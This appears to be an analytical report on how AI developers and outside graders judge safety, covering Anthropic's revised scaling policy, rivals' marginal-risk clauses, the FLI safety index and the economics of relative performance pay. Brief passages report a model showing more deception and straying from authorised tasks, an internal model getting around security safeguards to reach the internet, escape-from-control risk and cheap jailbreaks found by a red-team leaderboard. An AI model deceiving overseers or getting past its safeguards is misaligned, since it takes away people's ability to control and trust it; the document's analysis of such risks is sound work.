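Anthropic argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If one pauses to improve its safeguards while others continue without good ones, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In the invented case above, the total risk rises from 15% to 20% if the cautious developer is absent, and a promise to pause could have the same result.

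This is a better argument against pausing than for weakening a safeguard. A developer could lose its place at the frontier during a long pause, but many safeguards are far less burdensome. In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had introduced its present safeguards alone and at a reasonable cost, but it was worried about the later levels. The research organisation RAND considers it "currently not possible" to protect a model against top-priority operations by the most capable states, and expects that doing so will require government help.

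Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time a long laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic adopted the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it still had only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

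Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting and defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that the old policy worked when its goals were ambitious but achievable. He credits it with Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Those defences needed help from many departments that had other priorities. The next level of safeguards would have meant protecting models from state-backed thieves. He saw no way to do that within about two years unless Anthropic paused, perhaps for years, or slowed down almost as much, so the goal gave staff little to work towards. Similarly, he says he runs five kilometres faster when he tries for a personal record than when he tries for a world record.

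The high bar also put pressure on the people who measured the risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, which could be extremely damaging to the company and, Karnofsky thinks, would do the public little good. He doesn't believe anyone made an unreasonable decision, but he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. This is a serious objection to an absolute standard that a company applies to itself, but a much weaker one when somebody else applies the standard, because an outside judge, like a flight examiner, loses nothing by failing a candidate.

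Karnofsky still rejects Yudkowsky's view that modest improvements hardly matter, and he wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". But someone who thinks present methods fall far short won't be reassured that a company has met a goal it chose for being achievable. Anthropic does say in its recommendations for the industry what it thinks safety would require, but it doesn't promise to meet those requirements alone.

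### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many critics objected to the withdrawal of the promise as much as to the new policy. One commenter on Karnofsky's post said Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The company had always reserved the right to revise it, but the commenter thought a promise one can change at any time is not a commitment. They imagined a website whose owners promise never to share users' private messages, then change the privacy policy a week later and share them.

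Another critic said that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the promise to pause, and that some had made career decisions because of that promise. Karnofsky replied that new kinds of project often change almost beyond recognition, and that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. But he conceded that the old policy easily gave the impression of a binding promise to pause, and said that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

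The writer Zvi Mowshowitz also treats the change as a question of trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he lists a promise not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous among the abandoned commitments. The pause was never quite unconditional, since it had exceptions for rivals, and a careful reader could have known this. But a company that lets people rely on the promise and rarely mentions the exceptions is partly to blame when they feel misled.

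Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have prompted others to act. They doubted that people would react as strongly to a report that called the risk unacceptable and then justified going ahead.

They came to view the policy more favourably after studying it closely. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they thought it had only three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind when it had to pause. It could keep the promise and then use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else in return. They preferred the third option, and particularly valued the Risk Reports,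 which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and the new "roadmap" of specific safety goals.

Some of their doubts remain. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports, so it is "grading its own homework". Other companies may copy the looser commitments without copying the reports. And if Anthropic believes that only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for strong regulation.

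Anthropic still has an incentive to find that the absolute risk is low, because it then avoids the extra explanations and approvals it needs when it relies on marginal risk. But the incentive is much weaker than it was when a high estimate could have stopped the company's work.

### How other developers word the exception

Williams and colleagues compared the frameworks of thirteen organisations in October 2025 and found that at least six referred in some way to marginal risk relative to competitors. These clauses varied widely in how much they allowed.

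OpenAI had the most careful wording. If another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own only after it has "rigorously" confirmed the facts. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are stronger.

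In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept the view that certain safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry uses them. It may still lower the security of a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

Meta defines danger partly by comparison with other models. A model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies have equally dangerous models, an attacker who couldn't use one would use the other, so neither model is critical by this definition.

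Courts have faced the same problem in asbestos cases. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who works in five mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have developed cancer even without exposure in that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. Otherwise, each owner could escape responsibility because enough of the others had been just as careless.

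A voluntary code of practice helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the European Union's AI Act. The code appears to let a company compare its model with openly available ones when deciding how well to protect the model from theft. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a company may make the same comparison for other safeguards, such as those against misuse.

There is good reason to treat theft differently. Nobody needs to steal a model if they can download an equally capable one, and anyone can test the downloadable model's capabilities. The comparison is much less reliable when the rival's model is secret.

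### What a company would have to know

A company can responsibly use an exception like OpenAI's only if it establishes that the rival's model is as dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own won't meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues find serious problems with each of these checks.

Companies have trouble measuring how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, it hadn't yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company may know little more about a rival's model than what the rival has published, which may be incomplete or exaggerated. If it overestimates the rival's model, it may relax its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist.

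A rival's safeguards are just as hard to judge. Companies keep some of them secret for security or commercial reasons, and testing a model from outside won't reveal everything its developer did before release. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they can hardly be confident about a rival's.

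If each of the three judgements had an independent 80% chance of being right, all three would be right only about half the time. The mistakes will probably also be biased, because a company under competitive pressure can easily overrate its own safeguards and underrate a rival's.

The third check also depends on the kind of danger. Suppose four developers each pose a 1% risk of catastrophe. One then weakens its safeguards until its risk is 5%, and the other three respond by weakening theirs until each poses a 4% risk, which still leaves them safer than the first.

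| Situation | If only the most dangerous model matters | If each model is a separate danger |
|---|---|---|
| All four at 1% | 1% | 3.9% |
| One at 5%, three at 1% | 5% | 7.8% |
| One at 5%, three at 4% | 5% | 16.0% |

The middle column shows an idealized case of misuse, in which a terrorist finds and uses whichever model has the weakest safeguards. Once one developer has weakened its safeguards, the others add nothing to the risk by following. The marginal-risk clauses assume this situation.

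Weakening safeguards because a competitor's are weaker is rarely harmless in practice. Williams and colleagues point out that it adds no risk only if a terrorist knows which model is the most dangerous and can easily switch to it. Many would probably try a famous model first, so weakening its safeguards could help them even if a more dangerous model existed elsewhere. For the risk to stay the same, a second weakly protected model must also add nothing to the first. That is unlikely, because people can combine models with different strengths to do more harm than either allows alone.

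The last column represents the danger that models escape human control. If each model has its own chance of escaping, every developer that relaxes its safeguards adds almost 3 percentage points to the total risk. A rival's carelessness is then no excuse, because it doesn't make a developer's own model safer. Escaped models might even help one another. Accidents are similar, because the harm from bad medical advice, for example, grows with the number of people who receive it.

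A developer can have a sound case for relaxing safeguards against some kinds of misuse, especially when an equally capable model is free to download. The case is weakest for loss of control, the danger that most worries people who fear extinction. A clause that treats these dangers alike lets a developer relax safeguards even where it has no good argument for doing so.

OpenAI's requirement to stay safer than the careless rival helps only a little. It prevents OpenAI from becoming the worst developer, but all three followers in the example meet the requirement and still double the total risk.

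### Ten per cent at a time

Risk can also rise when no competitor is reckless. Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" effect, in which each company makes a small, apparently reasonable concession and nobody tracks the total. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of the same effect, which it calls "risk creep".

Suppose that a model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and that each later release carries 10% more risk than the one before. The first increase is a tenth of a percentage point. After ten steps, the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the original. After 24 steps, it is 9.8%. Six developers would reach that level with four releases each, without any of them accepting an increase of a full percentage point in a single release.

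A fixed limit of 2% would stop this process at the eighth step. A comparison with a fixed baseline would stop it even sooner. If no release could exceed the original risk by more than 10%, the risk per release would never rise above 1.1%. The risk creeps up because the baseline moves with every release, so a developer can avoid this by comparing every release with the same baseline.

Anthropic uses something like a fixed baseline for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It asks whether a well-funded team with the model could do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. The baseline is, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The test therefore gets no easier to pass if a careless rival releases a dangerous model in 2027.

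Companies in other industries rarely measure the risk they add against the risk their competitors already pose, although Williams and colleagues mention that similar reasoning appears in research on dangerous viruses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add little risk. But those laboratories operate under strict public oversight that AI developers mostly lack.

### Racing upwards

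Comparison with rivals can also make companies safer if they look at the best rival instead of the worst. The European rail rule GAMAB, for example, compares a new system with the best existing ones. Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguard follows the same approach.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes how it works in recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that Anthropic has the most influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

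Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that a race to the top works but considers Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the race could succeed completely and still leave every developer below the level of safety that survival requires. Developers would also have reached that inadequate level by competing to build superintelligence faster.

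### Standards that don't depend on rivals

In autumn 2026, developers held models back without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's own standards in alignment tests. The model reportedly showed more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in the same month OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained access to the internet.

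OpenAI applied a fixed standard to GPT-6.1 Astra, and the model failed to meet it. That result did not depend on how careless other companies were. But OpenAI had set the standard and graded the test itself. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders would need to see the tests and the pass mark to know whether the successor met the same standard.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Lotz reports that it put off pre-training, the first main stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision.

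In February Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. The events of the autumn weaken the assumption that a company can never wait for its safeguards without falling too far behind. They don't refute Karnofsky, since the delays may turn out to be short and Amodei presented Anthropic's delay as voluntary.

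Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. This rule doesn't depend on what rivals do, and the wait is the same for dangerous and harmless models unless Anthropic decides otherwise.

Amodei still regards a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He adds that he believes safe AI is possible, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this is an absolute standard with no exception for rivals. It fits badly with Anthropic's argument from collective action, because careless rivals would presumably still be racing when Anthropic stopped. The standard would also be hard to trigger, because someone can believe that safe AI is possible while having grave doubts about the next model.

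Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he proposes laws that would slow development for every company. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making them that small would require many years of slowdown. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. They disagree partly about how far present methods are from being good enough. A domestic law could be strict for American companies and still leave the total risk far too high.

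Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day as Anthropic's announcement. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to move past each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web, they suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

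A shared limit on AI systems' abilities would answer the collective-action argument, because no company would fall behind its rivals by respecting it. But it would not by itself limit risk. Developers would still have to agree on what makes safeguards adequate, and they could settle on whatever most of them already do, which would hold everyone to the same standard but one that is too low.

The US government may partly answer this question. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. Reuters reports that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards specify what the controls must achieve, none of the six could cite another's weaker safeguards as a reason to fall below them. If they only require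 each company to have controls and an auditor, a company could comply while its models became more dangerous with every release.

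## What do published safety grades measure?

While governments work out such standards, outsiders already grade AI companies in public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four report cards since December 2024. The latest, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. As of early December, the institute had not published a winter 2026 edition.

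### How the panel grades

The institute's staff collect what companies have published, along with news reports, test results and survey answers. For the July 2026 edition, they sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

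For the first edition of its index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the Future of Life Institute told reviewers to use an absolute scale "rather than just scoring companies relative to each other". In risk assessment, an A required a detailed understanding of all the risks from a company's systems, with outside verification. A C meant a serious effort with notable limitations, and an F meant the company had not seriously tried.

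The institute compares companies earlier, when it chooses what to grade. In 2024 it picked indicators that would show differences between companies and left out precautions where the evidence showed none. This makes sense for a ranking, but a fixed standard should include anything that matters for safety, even if all the companies look the same. For example, the institute can't assess how much companies spend to protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. A model that is easy to steal is dangerous even if every other developer is just as secretive.

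The grades therefore measure practices that outsiders can see. The institute admits that it has trouble distinguishing a company that does little from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. In 2024 it also lowered the transparency grade by one step for any company that ignored its survey. xAI answered and got a C for transparency. Anthropic, which only pointed to material it had already published, got a D+, even though it had published substantial safety tests of its models and xAI had not.

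### Four editions

| Edition | Companies graded | Best overall grade | Best grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | Anthropic, C (2.13) | Anthropic, D+ |
| July 2025 | 7 | Anthropic, C+ (2.64) | Anthropic, D |
| December 2025 | 8 | Anthropic, C+ (2.67) | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D |
| July 2026 | 9 | Anthropic, C+ (2.66) | Anthropic and OpenAI, D+ |

(The text of the July 2026 edition says that no company exceeds a C- for existential safety, but the best grade in its table is a D+.)

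Anthropic's overall score rose by half a point between the first two editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, but much of that rise may reflect changes to the index rather than rapid progress. The institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33. At least two-thirds of the rise came from a single domain, which the institute had renamed "information sharing" and largely rebuilt, and in which Anthropic went from a D+ to an A-. In the same second edition (2025), Anthropic's grade for existential safety fell from a D+ to a D. The panel's members have also changed over time, so small movements between editions mean very little.

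### What the average hides

Because the overall grade is an average, a company can make up for weakness in one domain with strength in another. If the panel had given Anthropic an F for existential safety in July 2026, its overall score would have fallen from 2.66 to about 2.4, still a C+. A company with an F for existential safety and an A in the other five domains would score 20/6, or 3.33, a B+. If the standard is survival, an F for existential safety should mean an F overall, just as a pilot who fails one area does not get the licence.

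Even that grade combines a company's strategy for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of its own models, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. In July 2026 the reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at any of the three leading companies, which scored above the others only because of their research and their help to outsiders. A rise from D to D+ could therefore reflect more research grants without a better plan. The research may still be valuable, but the grade doesn't measure how much safer anyone is.

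A high overall rank also doesn't mean that a company's models pose the least danger. A careful developer with very capable models may create more risk than a careless one whose models can't do much. The institute considered this problem in 2024, when it told reviewers to hold the leaders and larger companies to a higher standard. It also planned to raise the grades of xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), which had weaker models, by a third of a grade step, but dropped the idea for simplicity. The bonus would not have changed the ranking, and it was hardly an estimate of how much danger extra capability brings.

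### First in the field, and nobody passes

Since the first edition, news outlets have used the same table both to compare companies and to report that the industry is doing poorly. Among the headlines that the Future of Life Institute collected in December 2024, *TIME* asked which AI companies were "the Safest—and Least Safe", while *IEEE Spectrum* said that leading companies "Get Lousy Grades on Safety". A year later, Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) reported both that Anthropic ranked first and that it got a D for existential safety. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) likewise called Anthropic the highest scorer in an industry that was failing to combat existential threats.

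When safety grades are reported only as a ranking, readers don't learn whether the experts thought even the top company's practices were adequate. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) calls Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts". Krishan uses the phrase to introduce a criticism of Anthropic's military work, but the experts had graded practices and had not called any company safe. One of them described Anthropic's plan for reducing existential risk as "sensible but entirely inadequate".

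Six of the nine companies passed overall in July 2026, since only an F is a failing grade. The message that "nobody passes" comes from the existential safety domain and the reviewers' comments. A C+ conveys that message poorly, because most people associate it with a mediocre student who will still move up to the next class.

The institute promotes both the absolute and the comparative reading of its grades. For the December 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced in one headline that the industry was falling short and that the top performers were widening their lead. Companies have reason to prefer whichever reading suits them, or to reject the test. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Axios reported that Mistral, which came last in July 2026, said the index penalises developers who release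 models for anyone to download. Mistral argued that its customers can build in the controls they need, and that it is risky to let a few companies decide in private what is safe.

Mistral has a point about concentrated power, but its customers can also remove controls, and a company that releases its models openly can still publish a safety framework. Axios raised a broader doubt, noting that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns. A panel of optimists might well have given higher grades for existential safety, but that may not have changed the ranking, since most of the gap between Anthropic and Mistral comes from documents that Anthropic has published and Mistral hasn't.

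### An F with a ranking

Nate Soares of MIRI had tried to judge AI companies' safety policies both by comparison and by an absolute standard in October 2023, before the index existed. Ahead of a summit on AI safety, the British government had asked seven companies to describe their policies in nine areas. Soares looked at six of the replies and concluded that none was even minimally adequate, because every policy implied huge and unnecessary risks to civilisation. He still thought some were better than others in important ways, and ranked Anthropic's first, OpenAI's second and Meta's by far the worst. He also found that Anthropic and OpenAI met a much lower standard he had set, paying lip service to many of the right priorities.

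Soares would have given every company an F, although "some get a much higher F grade than others". An F is clearer than a C+ because it judges each company against a fixed bar, and good marks for transparency can't raise it. The ranking is still useful to someone who has to choose between the companies, such as an engineer with several job offers.

A second reviewer agreed with much of Soares's order but rated DeepMind far above Microsoft, and persuaded him to move DeepMind up a little. This reviewer also found the policies hard to grade from the documents alone. For example, one company offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a flaw and another offered $20,000, but it wasn't obvious that the difference mattered. Another group of reviewers also put Anthropic first. They had asked only whether each policy met the government's requests, not whether it was any good, so readers could easily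 mistake the top rank for approval.

Soares wanted governments to go further and appoint independent actuaries to estimate the risk from each company. Their figures would be rough because extinction risk is hard to estimate. But actuaries would at least try to measure the danger to the public, while the index measures what companies do and publish about that danger.

### Other ratings

The nonprofit SaferAI rates only companies' published safety frameworks. Its ratings don't independently confirm the Future of Life Institute's index, because the institute used SaferAI's assessment for the index's frameworks domain in July 2025. A year later, the institute still used SaferAI's indicators and evidence but had its own panel do the scoring. The institute has also relied on AI Lab Watch, a website where Zach Stein-Perlman listed what developers should do to prevent catastrophes and scored each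 developer on how much of it they did.

AI Lab Watch had the same trouble with hidden practices. One reader thought Google protected its systems better than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Stein-Perlman shared the impression but couldn't find objective criteria to capture it using public information. The reader also wondered how much can be learned from a company's activities compared with its incentives. Google has other sources of income, for instance, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling AI. A scorecard that counts good practices would miss both points in Google's favour.

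The research organisation FAR.AI avoids part of the problem by attacking the models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it measured what an attacker would have to spend to make each of four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its attempts failed on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but succeeded on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each.

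In the institute's ranking that same month, Google DeepMind came third and xAI got a failing grade. Both results can be right, since FAR.AI tested only one kind of safeguard on one model from each company. But a better safety framework would not stop a terrorist with $300 if that is enough to get past the model's safeguards.

FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards, consisting only of defences that some developers already use. This turns a comparison into a fixed requirement, much as the European rail rule does, and no company can say it is impossible to meet. The standard should work well against misuse, where Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that strong defences exist. It can't work well against loss of control, because no developer yet has a solution for the others to copy.

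### Has ranking made companies safer?

Competition may reward companies for putting profit before safety, so the Future of Life Institute hopes to put their reputations at stake by making their practices easy to compare. It has spoken of driving a "race to the top", the same phrase Amodei uses. Much of its advice is also comparative. In July 2025, it told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their full whistleblowing policies "to match OpenAI's transparency standard".

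The index's own records allow a rough test of this hope.

| Practice | Earlier edition | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework, among the six companies graded in 2024 | 3 (December 2024) | 5 |
| Answered the institute's survey | 2 of 6 (December 2024) | 5 of 9 |
| Published a whistleblowing policy | 1 of 7 (July 2025) | 2 of 9 |
| Ran trials with volunteers to see whether its flagship model would help someone make a biological weapon | 1 of 7 (July 2025) | none |
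| Kept its earlier promise to pause, among the four companies the panel discussed | not counted | none |

The first three rows show progress. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". Of the four companies the institute had urged to publish a whistleblowing policy, Anthropic has done so, Google DeepMind and Meta have disclosed some details, and xAI has done neither.

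Companies mostly improved their written documents. The practices that got worse are much more burdensome. Trials with volunteers take so long that newer models may make the results outdated, and a company that pauses could fall behind its rivals. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what rivals do. One would expect this pattern if companies compete for good grades where these are easy to earn, but five practices are too few to prove it.

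Anthropic has promised to try to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better at a similar cost. Published grades are little help in deciding when that promise applies, because a letter grade covers a whole domain and can't show how particular safeguards compare. Direct tests like FAR.AI's are more useful because they can show that one company's defence works where another's fails, though someone would still have to establish the cost.

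A ranking also can't show a retreat that all the leaders make together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind held the top three places both before and after they weakened their promises. The change should have lowered scores on the fixed scale, but Anthropic's overall score barely moved, from 2.67 in December 2025 to 2.66 in July 2026. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-, even though one reviewer wrote in the same edition that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed and gave it credit for outside reviews. Those are real merits, but they apparently outweighed the loss of the promise that had given the framework much of its force.

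None of this shows what the grades caused. The institute grades nearly all the leading developers, so there is no similar group of ungraded companies for comparison. All six companies graded in 2024 had already promised at a summit in Seoul to write safety frameworks, and by 2026 deadlines under European and American laws were approaching. Those laws could explain the new frameworks even if the index had no effect. The race for more capable models could explain the broken promises, and without public grades the companies might have retreated further.

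Better evidence that reputation is the cause would be companies improving more on practices the index covers than on equally cheap ones it leaves out, and doing so soon after a bad grade. Records of internal decisions would be better still, especially one showing that a company paid for a safeguard because a rival had scored higher. Tegmark's remark suggests that such discussions take place, but he runs the index, and his word is the only public evidence so far.

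## When does comparison with others show how well a person acted?

People who grade AI companies see documents and test results, but not how hard anyone tried. Employers have the same problem, and economists have worked out when comparing workers solves it. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), a Nobel Prize lecture, describes the basic model. A worker's result equals effort plus outside factors, and the employer can't separate the two. For example, a salesperson may sell little because of laziness or because of a recession.

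Holmström's rule is that an employer should use an extra measurement if and only if it reveals something more about what the worker did. Suppose an insured household can help prevent a burglary by locking its doors, but can't affect how much a burglar takes. A burglary is then evidence about whether the doors were locked, and the size of the loss adds no further evidence. So the insurer should make the household bear a fixed amount of any loss, as a reason to lock up, and pay the rest.

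Colleagues' results help show how well a person acted when the same outside factors affect everyone. A person's own results already depend on things they can't control, and comparing them with colleagues' results removes the effect of some of those things. Paying people according to the comparison may therefore be less unfair than it seems, even though they can't control what others do.

### Three flood banks

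Suppose three foremen each build a flood bank for their own village, putting in 3, 4 and 5 units of effort. Each unit adds a foot of height. The soil, which is the same in all three villages, adds a foot if it is good and takes one away if it is poor. A bank needs to be 10 feet high to hold back the river.

| Foreman | Effort | Height in good soil | Height in poor soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 3 | 4 feet | 2 feet |
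| Birch | 4 | 5 feet | 3 feet |
| Cole | 5 | 6 feet | 4 feet |

Someone who sees a single four-foot bank can't tell whether Ash built it in good soil or Cole built it in poor soil. Seeing all three banks shows which it was, because Cole's is two feet higher than Ash's in either soil. The ranking is right and Cole deserves the bonus, but all three villages still flood.

The comparison cancels out the effect of the soil, but the villagers need to know about the soil because it affects how much more work it would take to keep them dry. Similarly, if AI alignment turns out to be much harder than anyone expected, every developer's work will achieve less, but their ranking may not change.

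Whether the foremen have done enough also depends on how their work combines. If all three had worked on one bank in average soil, their combined 12 units would have been more than enough, even though none of them contributed 10 alone.

### When luck matters

Results also depend on luck that affects one person and not the others. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) compares paying people by rank with paying them by output. Comparing two people removes the difficulty they share but includes the luck of both. If each person's luck has a variance of 1, the difference between their results has a variance of 2. One person's result includes only that person's luck, but it is also affected by the shared difficulty. Comparing two people is therefore more accurate only if the shared difficulty varies more than individual luck does. Comparing a person with a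 larger group helps because the others' luck averages out. When a person is compared with the average of nine peers, the variance due to luck falls from 2 to about 1.1.

Lazear and Rosen also found that a fixed standard can motivate people just as well as a contest, at least if they don't mind risk. An employer can pay one amount to everyone who reaches the standard and a lower amount to everyone else. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that competition between workers is useful only for the information it provides.

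Ranking often takes less work than measurement. *Economic Contests* points out that a judge can choose the best essay without reading all the weaker ones carefully, and treats this as an advantage. It is an advantage for awarding a prize, but a judge who has only skimmed most of the essays has not learned whether any of them is good.

Comparing safety advocates works best when they have similar tasks and resources, such as two research groups with equal budgets that test the same models. It works badly for a lobbyist who seeks a treaty and a researcher inside a company. If the treaty fails and the research succeeds, the only reason may be that treaties are harder.

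### What people do to win

Birch could overtake Cole by building two feet higher or by secretly knocking two feet off Cole's bank. Either would win the bonus, but the second leaves a village in more danger. Gibbons and Murphy (1989), in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers*, warn that pay based on rank rewards people for sabotaging their colleagues, colluding with them to shirk, and seeking jobs where their colleagues will be incompetent.

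Cartels provide some evidence that firms worry about sabotage. A chief executive whose pay depends on beating rival firms may cut prices so far that everyone loses money. Cartel members have less to fear from this because they have agreed to limit competition. Bloomfield, Marvão and Spagnolo (2020), in *Relative performance evaluation, sabotage, and collusion*, found that firms in known cartels were about 60% more likely than other firms to pay their executives partly by comparison with peers. The figure was about 130% in industries with few competitors, where one firm can hurt another most easily. Firms often dropped such pay after the authorities broke up their cartel. The study covers only cartels that were caught, but the pattern is consistent with fear of sabotage normally discouraging this kind of pay.

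Safety advocates compete for a limited number of donors, recruits and meetings with officials, so they too can gain when a rival loses standing. Alexander raises this danger when he complains that MIRI would use its support to attack other advocates. But people will also attack a group if they sincerely believe it is making extinction more likely, and outsiders see the same behaviour in both cases. It would be better evidence of rivalry if a group criticised its closest funding competitors more harshly than it criticised others for the same conduct, but there seems to be no study of this. Unlike salespeople competing for a bonus, advocates also share an interest in survival. That probably restrains deliberate sabotage, but it does less to restrain people who have persuaded themselves that whatever helps their group helps humanity.

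The usual remedy is to make winning matter less. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, Lazear (1989) argues that when people are rewarded for outperforming each other, smaller differences in pay reduce uncooperative behaviour. If two groups are competing for a single $1 million grant, for example, the donor could cut the gap between winner and loser from $1 million to $200,000 by giving them $600,000 and $400,000 instead. In Lazear and Rosen's model, a smaller gap also weakens the incentive to work hard, but this should matter fairly little for people who would work on the problem anyway because they fear extinction.

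The foremen could also agree to halve their efforts. Cole would still come first and Ash last, so the bonuses would not change, but the banks would be even lower. Lazear and Rosen assume that contestants don't collude in this way. It is very hard to imagine safety advocates explicitly agreeing to do little, since there are many of them and some think their own lives are at stake. But a shared habit can have much the same effect. If no group checks its old predictions in public, none loses standing by failing to do so. Similarly, the leading AI companies all weakened their promises to pause, without a pact, and kept their places in the published grades.

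The choice of comparison group is probably the most serious problem for advocates of comparison, because nobody sets it. Birch ranks second among the three foremen, but would rank first if Cole moved away and last if someone better replaced Ash. An employer usually decides in advance who competes with whom, but a company's admirers can wait until they have seen the results and then compare it with its most reckless rival. Its critics can likewise compare it with a flattering picture of some other industry. Bensinger compared effective altruists with the scientists and officials who might have filled their roles, which is a sensible group, but hardly anybody can observe how those people would have acted.

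*Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) reviews five decades of work on when to rank people against each other. Ranking suits people who face similar risks, such as traders in the same stock market, but when people's efforts help one another, it is better to reward the group for its joint result. People's efforts help one another in much safety work. A researcher who demonstrates a dangerous behaviour gives a campaigner better evidence, and a campaigner who wins a new rule may force companies to use the researcher's methods.

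Joint rewards, however, let people leave the work to others. If ten groups share the credit equally, a group that adds 100 units of value gets credit for 10. A donor who wants both effort and cooperation might judge each group partly by its own work and partly by how much other groups used that work.

### Aiming for the middle

Comparison also affects how good people try to be. *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* (Schwitzgebel, 2019) argues that most people look at how their peers behave and aim to be about as good, rather than trying to meet a fixed moral standard.

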